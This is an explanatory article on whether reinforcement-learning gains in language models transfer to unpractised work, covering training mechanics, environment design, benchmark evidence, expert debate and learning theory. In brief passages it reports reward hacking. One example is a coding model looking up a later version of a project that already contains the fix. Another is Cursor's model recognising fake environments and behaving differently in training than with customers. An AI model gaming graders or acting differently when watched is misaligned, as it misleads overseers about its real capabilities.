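# Whether reinforcement learning gains transfer to new tasks or need ever more training environments

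## What reinforcement learning environments are and what transfer means

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a sandboxed code repository or a working copy of an office program, in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The practice became popular with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and has since spread to spreadsheets, websites and customer databases. People want help with far more kinds of work than anyone has simulated, so it matters whether training on mathematics, code and a limited set of simulated software also makes a model better at work it never practised, or whether each new kind of work needs its own environments.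 Researchers call improvement on unpractised work "transfer", and they disagree about how much of it there is.

### Pretraining, then practice

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). In the process, the model picks up facts, styles and a fair amount of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is called a base model, though studies of reinforcement learning usually use that term for whatever model the run under study starts from, even if it has already had further training.

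Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model worked examples to imitate, so a person or another model must first produce good solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need those solutions, because the model produces its own attempts and the developer supplies tasks and a way to score them. The scores may reflect people's preferences between answers, or they may come from a rule or test that checks the answer. The second kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most of the argument about transfer is about it.

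*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early public demonstration of how much RLVR can add. DeepSeek's researchers trained a model called R1-Zero directly from the base model, without any worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They note that the pretraining text held a good deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could find and strengthen the good ones.

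### One training step

The R1-Zero run is a convenient specimen because its loop is so plain. At each step the training program drew 32 questions. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differed. One complete attempt is a rollout, and a step therefore produced 512 of them. A grader, here a short program, gave a rollout 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong (a further component rewarded the required layout). The update then compared each rollout with the others on the same question:

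advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), changes the model's weights to make token sequences with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much one step can change those probabilities. Each step uses another 32 questions, so the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. The model gets one reward for the whole rollout and no feedback on which lines of the solution were good, so it takes very many rollouts for the model to favor the habits that tend to precede right answers.

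The same arithmetic explains why a task that always fails or always succeeds teaches the model nothing. If all 16 rollouts score 0, the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a pass rate near zero the dead zone. If the model passes a task with probability *q*, all *G* rollouts get the same score with probability *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. For groups of eight, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that 43% of groups carry no signal at a pass rate of 10%, and 66% at a pass rate of 5%. The signal is strongest when about half the rollouts succeed, because the variance of a pass-or-fail score, *q*(1 − *q*), peaks there. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek did, flattens that peak but doesn't remove it, according to *Restoring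 the Sweet Spot* (2026).

People who build tasks have rules of thumb for how difficult a task should be. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. As a model improves, more tasks become too easy to be useful for training, so developers would need a steady supply of harder ones even if transfer were perfect.

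### Three environments

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take and the context that determines what those actions do. A task is a goal inside an environment, along with a grader that determines whether, or to what extent, the model met it.

A mathematics problem barely needs an environment, because the model's only action is to write. One problem in DeepSeek's data takes positive numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that add up to 17, defines *S*ₙ as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2*k* − 1)² + *a*ₖ²) for *k* from 1 to *n*, and asks for the one *n* at which *S*ₙ is a whole number. The minimum is √(*n*⁴ + 289), and the answer is 12. The grader checks only the model's final answer against the reference answer, so a lucky guess gets full marks. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

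A model can do much more in a code repository. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments. Each of their 1,000 repository tasks starts with a real project frozen at one point in its history and a request for a specific change. The model reads files, edits them and runs programs through a command line. Two sets of tests then grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests, which the model never sees, check the new behaviour; they fail on the original code and pass once the change is made correctly. Pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. The score is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that succeed, so a rollout that passes 3 of 12 earns 0.25, but the score falls to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. Partial credit also shrinks the dead zone, since eight failed rollouts seldom fail to the same degree.

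Office software is harder to simulate. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 imitation web applications, including a mail program. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. Before each rollout, the training system loads a starting state into the application, such as an empty inbox, a backlog of hundreds of messages, or a project deadline with several threads awaiting a reply. The instruction, starting state and grader have to fit one another, and an expert needs hours to write one set by hand, so Wang and colleagues had AI coding agents do it. One agent built the starting and finished states. Another wrote the grader without access to the first agent's scripts, because a single agent doing both jobs tended to write graders that re-checked its own construction steps.

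Grading by screenshot is risky in such software because a document can look right on screen while the saved file is wrong. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses code to check the application's databases, settings and saved files, with about seven checks per task and a score equal to the share that pass. These checks agreed with human judges more often than a language model judge did. All graders are open to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the task. For example, a model working in a code repository may look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix.

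### What "more environments" can mean

A developer who reports training on more environments may have added one of several things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, sort the practice by what the developer adds. In the mail program the cases look like this:

- More attempts (they call it trajectory scaling): the model tries the same deadline task another thousand times, or the developer collects better recordings of it.
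- More tasks under fixed rules (task scaling): new inboxes, new goals and new constraints, while the buttons and their effects stay as they were.
- New worlds with different rules (environment scaling): a spreadsheet, or a mail system that the model operates by typed commands, or one in which messages arrive while it works.

They argue that only new worlds train a model to work out unfamiliar rules. To test whether a world is new, they ask whether any sequence of actions could reveal a difference between two programs. If none could, the two count as one environment, however different their code. They class a system that generates whole websites but checks only that the paths needed for particular tasks work as task scaling.

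These distinctions make published counts hard to compare. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment commonly holds a single task, whereas one clone of an office application may support hundreds. A coding vendor could count Surge AI's 1,000 repository tasks as 1,000 environments. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme they are closer to 1,000 tasks, because the model works on all of them through the same command line and under the same kind of test. The *CUA-Gym* collection has 110 environments and 32,112 tasks, but neither number alone measures how varied the training was.

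### Measuring transfer

Transfer is a subtraction: the model's score after training, on tasks of a kind it did not train on, minus its score on the same tasks before. It can be negative. It also depends on how far the test lies from the training, and the distances run roughly in this order:

- New tasks in the same environment, such as an unfamiliar inbox in the familiar mail program.
- New environments in the same domain, such as a calendar program after practice on mail, or an unfamiliar set of tools for a coding model.
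- A new domain, such as contract law after mathematics.

A gain on tasks similar to the training environments is weak evidence about gains on very different tasks. Wang and colleagues' smaller model gained 7.6 percentage points on a test of desktop software much like its training pool and 3.7 on WebArena, a browser test held out of training. Their larger model gained 10.4 points on the desktop test and 2.0 on WebArena. Most people would expect gains to shrink in this way as the test moves further from the training tasks.

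The Surge AI run does not follow this pattern. After training on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks, the model improved by 4.7 points (from 60.1% to 64.8%) on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format matches the training tasks. It improved by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses an unfamiliar harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps). On SWE-Marathon, which combines another unfamiliar harness with projects that take several hours, its score rose from 5% to 25%. These results don't establish that transfer grows with distance from the training tasks, because SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the model went from solving one to solving five, and gains from bases of 5% and 60% are not directly comparable. All the tests also involve coding or command-line work, so they are weak evidence about transfer to a new domain. Surge AI sells such tasks, which is another reason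 to want an independent replication.

The "before" score can also mislead. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Surge AI's starting model scored 31.0% on the public leaderboard but 26.5% when the company ran it in the same harness. That difference is nearly as large as the SWE-Bench Pro gain. Mehta and colleagues used the higher figure, which makes their claimed improvement smaller. Wang and colleagues had their models imitate 3,578 successful rollouts by a Claude model before RL, so using a score from before the imitation stage would count any gains from imitation as gains from RL. Overlap between training and test tasks would also inflate measured transfer. Mehta and colleagues checked for overlap and found none, and four of their six benchmarks came out after they had collected the training data.

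### What hangs on the answer

If transfer is weak, a model gets good at what its developers have simulated, and each further skill requires someone to build the setting, write the tasks and devise a grader that the model cannot cheat. DeepSeek's researchers reasoned this way about R1, which could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. They wrote that an environment for tool use is not hard to build, so they expected to fix the problem in the next version. Writing looked harder because they knew of no dependable way to score it. Skills like writing would lag for as long as nobody can grade them, and the cost of building environments for the rest would grow with each skill added. Contracts for environments already often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

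If transfer is strong, a narrow set of training environments may be enough. Mehta and colleagues think their model learned habits for finishing work, such as covering the whole request and testing against the requirement, more than it learned facts about software. They infer this from reading paired rollouts on tasks that the trained model newly solved, a selection that favours cases where training helped. Such habits would be useful in almost any job, so a developer who could teach them with a few thousand coding tasks would have little reason to build environments for every occupation.

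Zhang and colleagues, who argue for training in new worlds, concede that more tasks in one fixed world may bring most of the practical benefit where a product's interface is stable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, that merely adding more varied environments brings diminishing returns. A developer deciding what to build next would want to know the existing set's coverage, meaning the share of the tasks people care about that it already includes, and how quickly the gains fade on tasks outside it.

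## What developers and critics predict about transfer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects RL gains to transfer once training is broad enough. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), he compared RL with the early history of pretraining. OpenAI's first GPT model, as he remembers it, learned from about a billion words of fan fiction, and getting better at fan fiction did little for its predictions of other kinds of text. Researchers started to see generalisation only with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, he says, the model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen, though the fit was "not great".

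Amodei thinks RL is following the same path. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects models to generalise better as the range of tasks widens. On this view, a company builds a spreadsheet environment more to add variety than to teach spreadsheets, and GPT-2's builders added more web pages for the same reason.

### How far the analogy goes

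The analogy suggests that training on mathematics and code will not be enough, since GPT-1 was the narrow model and transferred poorly. The history supports the view that models transfer after broad training, but it doesn't show how broad that training must be. Amodei has consistently emphasized breadth. He says that a document he wrote in 2017 listed a broad distribution of data among seven things that matter, including computing power and training time.

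Variety also took much less work to get in pretraining, because people had already written the web pages and a program could collect them. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that nobody has yet created an equivalent corpus for RL, and that people have to construct most of the tasks from scratch. If RL needs a jump in variety like the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, people will have to build most of the additional tasks.

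Amodei also cites as evidence other companies' reports that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. He says Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of RL tasks. But a model with no transfer at all could produce the same curves if the developer trained it on each kind of task. A test of his view would hold the total amount of training fixed, spread it over more kinds of environment, and measure scores on kinds left out of training. If those scores stayed flat as the number of kinds in training grew from a handful to thousands, RL would not be repeating the history of pretraining.

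Amodei also claims that gains on easily verified tasks already transfer to tasks that are hard to verify. He sees a 90% chance that AI will reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his one fundamental doubt concerns hard-to-verify work, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel replied that people get good at both kinds of work, so the emphasis on verification sounded like a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei answered that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from one kind to the other, but he gave no figures. The failure he can imagine is partial, with models mastering all the easily verified work but only some of the rest. That makes his claim hard to refute, since almost any result between no transfer and full transfer would fit it.

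### Why would a general learner need to practise Excel?

Patel's main objection draws on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and the author of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods which exploit more computing power beat hand-built cleverness. Patel warned that the paraphrase might not match Sutton's own view. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn to use Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser without billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice software.
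2. Developers have to build environments to teach models these same skills.
3. So the models lack whatever it is that lets people learn this way, and scaling up RL is scaling the wrong thing.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn on the job, so there is no point in training skills in beforehand, or they won't, in which case human-level general AI is not close.

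Amodei granted that there is a "genuine puzzle" here but guessed that it doesn't matter. He saw nothing special about RL, because pretraining also uses trillions of tokens, far more than any person reads. A language model starts from random weights, whereas a person starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. He therefore placed training between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, and said that a trained model learns very well from its context, which can now be a million tokens long. Patel then asked why anyone would build the environments if models can already learn this way. Amodei said that he couldn't speak for other companies and returned to the GPT-2 analogy.

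That reply explains why a company might want many environments, but not why it would want a copy of one particular program. A developer buying for variety would have little reason to prefer a copy of Slack to an invented messaging program, as long as both were new to the model. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes purchases that seem aimed more at covering particular programs, in which a model starts working well in Slack or Google Docs because its developer trained it there.

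The second premise of Patel's argument is weaker than it looks, though. Transfer could be strong but incomplete, so that a model with no Excel practice completes 70% of the Excel tasks its customers give it. A company with millions of such customers would still pay for an environment that raised the figure to 85%. The purchase would show that the practice was worth its price, but would be little evidence of how well the model did without it. Patel's dilemma has the same gap, because a model could learn slowly in training and still be able to handle most unfamiliar software afterward.

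Patel has since expanded on the point about slowness. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. He doesn't think evolution accounts for the difference. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights run to terabytes, so he argues that the genome has no room for a pretrained brain. Evolution also can't explain, in his view, why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each further skill, and he says every skill takes at least hundreds of human experts. Part of his evidence is data companies' job listings, which seek specialists for tasks such as turning old documents into polished Word files. Like the Excel purchase, the listings show what developers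 are buying, which limits them as evidence.

In the same essay he concedes that a company can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training because it pays once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and that common office tasks come up often enough to include in training. His objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that current methods will soon produce something that learns like a person than against the claim that they will produce a useful accountant's assistant.

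Patel's best evidence for weak transfer is computer use, meaning work done through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Such work is easy to check (either the item was ordered or it wasn't), yet in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he notes that models have improved at it much more slowly than at code or mathematics. He explains that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run thousands of identical attempts at once. Developers can easily make a thousand copies of a code repository, but a thousand agents practising the same Amazon checkout would soon be blocked, so somebody has to build a copy of the shop first. If coding skill transferred strongly, a lack of copied shops wouldn't have held models back so much. But Patel lists other causes too, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the amount of context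 that video consumes, so the slow progress isn't clear evidence of poor transfer.

The same essay names kinds of work that models can't practise in a data centre, such as winning an election, arguing court cases or building a company. Results may take years, and nobody can repeat an attempt with one decision changed. If training doesn't transfer to this work, developers can't compensate by building more environments, and models would have to learn from small amounts of real experience.

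Patel calls it an open empirical question whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a general intelligence. His position would look wrong if models kept getting better at particular programs after developers stopped training on them.

### Covering the work, or teaching good habits

Ashvin Nair worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 and now leads model development at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. He agrees with Amodei that developers should train on a wide range of work, but for nearly the opposite reason. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he calls RL a "weird funny tool" whose results are peaky. He says it can make a model the best in the world at what it practises without much effort, but the gains don't reach far beyond that. He concludes that developers should bring economically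 useful tasks into the training set. He does expect "some generalization" from training on everything together, so he and Amodei differ by degree, and the difference would show in work that neither has trained models on.

Nair reached this view through a puzzle. In 2022 he would have assumed that an AI able to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, would have more or less finished the field's work. OpenAI's models reached that level, which most programmers can't, yet most programming jobs stayed unautomated. Weak transfer from contests to jobs would explain this, but so would a lack of information about the job, which Nair also mentions. His work at OpenAI involved a year of experiments on training settings, and he remembered the resulting graphs. A model would need all of that information to replace him, however well its skills transferred.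 He thinks models are often held back by missing information rather than missing intelligence. The more often that is true, the weaker the Olympiad puzzle is as evidence about transfer.

Ross Taylor led work on the Galactica language model at Meta and has since founded a startup. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, from mid-2025, he says people "greatly overstated" the failure of reasoning models to generalise beyond mathematics and code. He argues, much as Mehta and colleagues did to explain their coding model's gains, that practice on checkable problems teaches general habits, in this case not answering too early, checking the work and considering alternatives. *The Problem with Reasoners*, an early essay on such models, reports nearly the reverse. It says that on problems outside mathematics and code, DeepSeek's R1 dropped even the style of reasoning it used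 on mathematics. In principle, anyone could test the two claims by reading a model's reasoning on a legal question and looking for these habits. If they don't appear, or appear without improving the answers, Taylor's explanation is wrong.

He also says that although habits lift performance everywhere, reaching the very top level outside mathematics and code probably takes data from the field in question, though perhaps not much. He repeats a rumour that OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, needed only about 1,000 to 2,000 well-made rubrics, which are lists of points for a grader to check in an answer. If the rumour is true, adding a new domain depends less on the number of tasks than on the skill of the people writing them. Taylor thinks that people generally build the wrong environments, such as puzzles and games, and should start from the new ability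 they want to see. He says OpenAI itself began with mathematics, logic and puzzles and later had to broaden out.

### Full marks in every environment

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers to imagine that superintelligence has not arrived by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment while some gap between simulation and reality still blocked everything else. He said something similar had already happened with chess and hard mathematics, where people expected a machine that solved them to change the world, but it changed rather little. He thinks the scenario is unlikely because researchers already see RL generalise in practice, and because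 learning from experience after release would also have to remain unsolved. Like Amodei, he gave no measurements for the first reason.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge. He said a new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so of use, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself well enough. He finds it hard to say how many more times this cycle will repeat. In an earlier interview with Patel, he had expected better models to learn to recover from mistakes with only a little data, or by generalising from other abilities. Models still check themselves poorly, which suggests that Taylor's habits are far from complete, but they may have improved a great deal, so this doesn't refute Schulman. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, thought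 the answer depended on how far current training methods, including ever more RL environments, fall short of the best learner that could run on a chip.

The gap Millidge has in mind comes from robotics. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* illustrates it with two robots. One learns to walk in simulation and then walks on a real floor with no changes, because the floor stays still. The other learns to hammer a nail in simulation but fails with a real hammer, because slight errors in the simulated forces between hammer and hand teach it a technique that doesn't work. Code is easier to simulate because programming languages have exact rules. Law, sales and architecture involve other people, whom nobody can simulate well, so the article's writer doubts that AI will disrupt such professions on a large scale in 2027 or 2028.

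Even for code, training environments don't fully match real use. Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one. When it does, he says, it starts reward hacking and behaves differently in training than it does with customers.

This gap can have causes other than poor transfer. A model could fail at real email because the practice program was a bad copy, and a better copy would fix that. But strong transfer would also shrink the gap, since a model that copes with unfamiliar programs should cope with small differences between the copy and the real one. We can't tell from rising benchmark scores whether this is happening. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in which a model receives documents and produces a new one, the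 best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year, according to Understanding AI. But the test leaves out clients and colleagues, and the gain could have come from transfer or from training on similar documents. Evidence against Millidge's gloomy scenario would have to come from workplaces, where models would need to do about as well as they do on the tests.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

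Insiders' views on transfer deserve attention because they have seen results that outsiders haven't. Taylor complains that most academic RL experiments use too little computing power to show what matters at scale, whereas insiders have seen the large runs. Nair recalls a conference where forecasters expected AI to score perhaps 20% on a hard mathematics benchmark by 2027, even though OpenAI already had unreleased models that scored higher. So when Amodei and Millidge say they have seen transfer, they have probably seen some.

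None of them gives a measured gain on held-out work, so their remarks don't establish how much transfers, and "substantial" could mean two points or twenty. All of them also have a stake in the question. Anthropic needs investors to believe that its models will keep getting more general. Cursor can train on what its own users do, and updates its code-completion model about every two hours. Nair's view that practice must resemble the real work therefore suits his employer, though he says the view came first and drew him to the job. Labelbox, which sells RL environments, sponsored Patel's interview with Amodei. Patel also says he chose his three guests partly because their "openish" companies let them speak on the record, so that discussion leaves out people at more secretive laboratories, who may have the best evidence.

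The concessions that developers and critics make deserve more trust than their forecasts, because a concession weakens the speaker's own case. Amodei admits that he can't fully explain why models need so much more data than people do, and Patel admits that inefficient training may pay for itself many times over. To estimate how much the gains transfer, outsiders need to know which tasks were used in training, and the companies running the largest experiments rarely publish that.

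## What theory says about how many training tasks are needed

None of the developers who report transfer say how many kinds of task transfer requires, and no theorem covers language models working in office software. But theoretical results for simpler learners explain why an agent can score perfectly in every training environment and still fail in a new one. They also show that a developer can't judge a set of training tasks by its size alone.

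### Perfect in training, stuck on something new

Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, summarises a paper written with Jad Rahme and four others, and begins with a game in which an agent has to name what a picture shows. A right guess ends the round, while a wrong guess loses a point and the agent must guess again at the same picture. Once the agent knows the training pictures, it does best to name the right label immediately, so RL produces an agent that always gives the same label for a given picture. If it misreads a new picture, it repeats the wrong label until the round runs out.

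Suppose that a round allows ten guesses, and that a new picture leaves the agent 60% sure of a coat and 40% sure of a T-shirt. Here is what three ways of playing cost on average:

- Saying "coat" every time loses ten points whenever the picture shows a T-shirt, so 4 points on average.
- Picking at random each time, with "coat" coming up about 55% of the time, loses about 1 point.
- Saying "coat" and switching to "T-shirt" if that fails loses 0.4 points.

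On the training pictures, an agent that eliminates wrong labels scores the same as one that repeats its previous guess, because neither guesses wrong there. Training with this reward therefore doesn't favor elimination, even though it would work ten times better on the new picture.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general result. A limited set of training environments leaves many possible worlds open, all of which fit what the agent has seen but which differ elsewhere. Give each possible world *M* a probability in the light of the training data. In every episode, draw one of them and put the agent in it without revealing which one it is. A policy π (a rule for choosing actions) then scores

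*J*(π) = sum over *M* of P(*M* given the training data) × (expected reward of π in *M*)

Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that determines the outcome. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's ignorance. In the guessing game, the agent can see the picture but not the rule that labels it. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy generalises as well as the training data allow if and only if it maximises *J*. Good policies for such problems usually remember what has already failed, and they may act at random or act to gather information.

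RL can remove a model's habit of checking before it acts. In an invented example, a model practises on one mail program, where a box-shaped icon archives a message. Archiving the message earns 1, and each extra step reduces the reward by 0.05. Clicking immediately earns 1, while hovering over the icon first to read its name earns 0.95, so RL trains the hovering away. In an unfamiliar program, there might be a 20% chance that the box means "delete for good". Clicking immediately would then earn 0.8 on average, while hovering first would still earn 0.95, because the model could choose the right icon. More attempts in the original program would only strengthen the habit of clicking without checking.

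A developer could fix this by training on many mail programs whose icons mean different things, so that hovering is worthwhile on average. This would work only if the model couldn't recognise each program and memorise its icons. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) shows a similar shift in transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, which went from behaving like predictors that had memorised their training tasks to behaving like predictors that generalise as the variety of those tasks increased. The experiments used simple prediction tasks, such as drawing balls from urns, and no RL, so they show that variety can cause the shift but not how much variety an office agent would need.

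The standard algorithms in Ghosh's argument learn policies without memory, whereas a language model reads its own transcript and can see that "coat" has already failed. But training may not reward it for using that information. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RL on reasoning problems need not teach a model to do so, because a policy that outputs memorised training answers is already optimal. If four answers are equally likely at test time, a fixed policy earns 1/4 on average, while one that drops each failed answer and tries another earns 1. The comparison favours the adaptive policy, since it sees a reward after every try and a model answering a customer's question doesn't. A coding agent comes closer to having this feedback because it can run the program and read the error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained models to repeat a token from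 the prompt exactly three times, then tested them on different tokens. Ordinary RL memorised the training answers and failed the test, while their method, which keeps several candidate answers in play and drops those the rewards rule out, learned to switch.

Ghosh concedes that nobody can compute the epistemic POMDP exactly for most problems of interest. LEEP, a rough approximation to it, beat a standard algorithm on four games with generated levels.

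### Counting the ways in which tasks differ

Training on more environments doesn't help an agent generalise if the environments have nothing in common. Knowing the codes of 999 combination locks, each chosen at random, doesn't help someone open the thousandth. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) therefore treats efficient generalisation as impossible in general and looks for kinds of similarity that make it possible. For example, screwing on a bottle cap and turning a doorknob both involve a robot turning its wrist. According to *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), theory suggests that in the worst case the environments must share an optimal policy. Two office programs with different buttons don't meet that condition, so any transfer between them has to come from similarities that the worst-case analysis leaves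 out.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, measure that structure by its dimension, meaning the number of independent ways in which tasks differ. In one of their examples an agent must find a goal somewhere on a half-circle. The agent can stand anywhere on a plane, but a single number, the angle of the goal, distinguishes one task from another. The dimension is therefore 1, and the best agent searches along the arc until it finds the goal. Their method estimates how tasks are spread from the training tasks and then trains on that estimate. With *n* training tasks drawn from the same spread as the test tasks, the method's shortfall from the best possible policy stays below a constant times

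(log *n* ÷ *n*)^(α ÷ (2α + *d*))

where *d* is the dimension and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the probability of a task varies. At α = 1, leaving the logarithm aside, halving this bound takes 2^(2 + *d*) times as many training tasks. That is 8 times as many when *d* is 1 and 4,096 times as many when *d* is 10. If the tasks have no structure at all, the dimension is enormous. An environment with only 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs needs 480 numbers to describe it.

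*MAMBA* (2024) extends the point to jobs made of several sub-tasks. If a learner treats such a job as a whole, the exponent includes the sum of the sub-tasks' dimensions. Five sub-tasks of dimension 2 make a job of dimension 10, which has a factor of 4,096, compared with 16 for a single sub-task. A model that learned to handle the sub-tasks separately might therefore need far fewer training jobs. These results are guarantees, and a learner can do better than they require. Nobody knows the dimension of office work, but it may be low if most jobs recombine a few skills.

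### Tasks that cover the shared features

A developer also has to choose which tasks to train on. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider prediction tasks that all rely on one shared representation, a set of features computed from the input, with each task adding its own rule for turning features into an answer. The learner first fits the shared part on *n* training tasks with *s* examples each. It then fits the rule for a new task from *m* fresh examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

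(1 ÷ ν) × √((*C*shared + *n* × *C*own) ÷ (*n* × *s*)) + √(*C*own ÷ *m*)

*C*shared measures how complicated the shared part can be, and *C*own measures how complicated a single task's rule can be. With plenty of training data, the first term becomes small, and a new task needs only enough examples to learn its own rule. In one case, a classifier with 10,000 inputs and 10 shared features would need roughly a thousandth as many examples as it would without the training tasks.

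The number ν measures diversity, meaning how well the training tasks cover the features that new tasks may use. Suppose there are three features, which are reading a specification, checking one's own work, and judging what a reader already knows. If every training task uses only the first two, a thousand more such tasks won't teach the third, and that practice won't help with a new task that depends on it. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, when the rules are simple weighted sums, there must be at least as many training tasks as shared features, and the tasks' weights must span all of those features, so three well-chosen tasks could be enough in this example.

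Training tasks need to give each feature substantial weight. Suppose three training tasks each draw on a different feature with full weight, and then the third task's weight falls to a tenth. Their measure ν drops to a hundredth of its former value. The first term grows a hundredfold, and bringing it back down takes 10,000 times as many training examples.

Their result also bears on whether developers should add environments or add attempts in existing ones. An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues shrank only with the number of tasks, which suggested that extra examples within a task can't improve performance on new ones. The bound above shrinks with every example, provided the tasks are diverse. A developer whose environments already cover the shared features could therefore keep gaining from more practice in them, but extra practice won't supply features that the environments lack.

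One language-model experiment agrees weakly with the theory. *Forge* (2026) trained models by RL on optimisation puzzles and tested them on other kinds of problem. Training on 10 kinds of puzzle gave a score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for training on 3 kinds with 3.3 times as much data per kind. The greater variety made up for having less data per kind, but a 0.6-point difference is too small to support the paper's advice that developers should put task diversity first.

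### Assumptions that language-model training breaks

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks draw their inputs from one common distribution, but mathematics problems and screenshots of a mail program come from different ones. A feature that the model uses well on one kind of input may never become active on the other, so covering the features, as the paper defines it, is probably still necessary for transfer but no longer sufficient.

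They also assume that the learner gets fresh examples of the new task. Tests of transfer usually give the model only an instruction, and with *m* = 0 the second term is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Examples in the prompt might partly make up for this. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of learning from the prompt, that diverse training can make a learner succeed on inputs that had zero probability in training. Its experiments found the same in transformers such as GPT-2. This suggests that diverse training could help a model whose user supplies examples, but it is weaker evidence for a model that gets only a one-sentence instruction.

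The theory also assumes that the new task uses the same features as the old ones and adds only a rule of the permitted kind. A developer can't check this in advance for a subject such as contract law. The theory also concerns learning from labelled examples already collected. In RL the model's own behaviour determines its data, so a task in the dead zone can't supply a missing feature.

In the theory, the learner discovers the shared features from the training tasks, but a language model starts RL with features it learned from trillions of words in pretraining. If those features are already good, RL may only have to teach the model to use them, and far fewer training tasks might be enough for the gains to transfer.

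### A toy model of coverage

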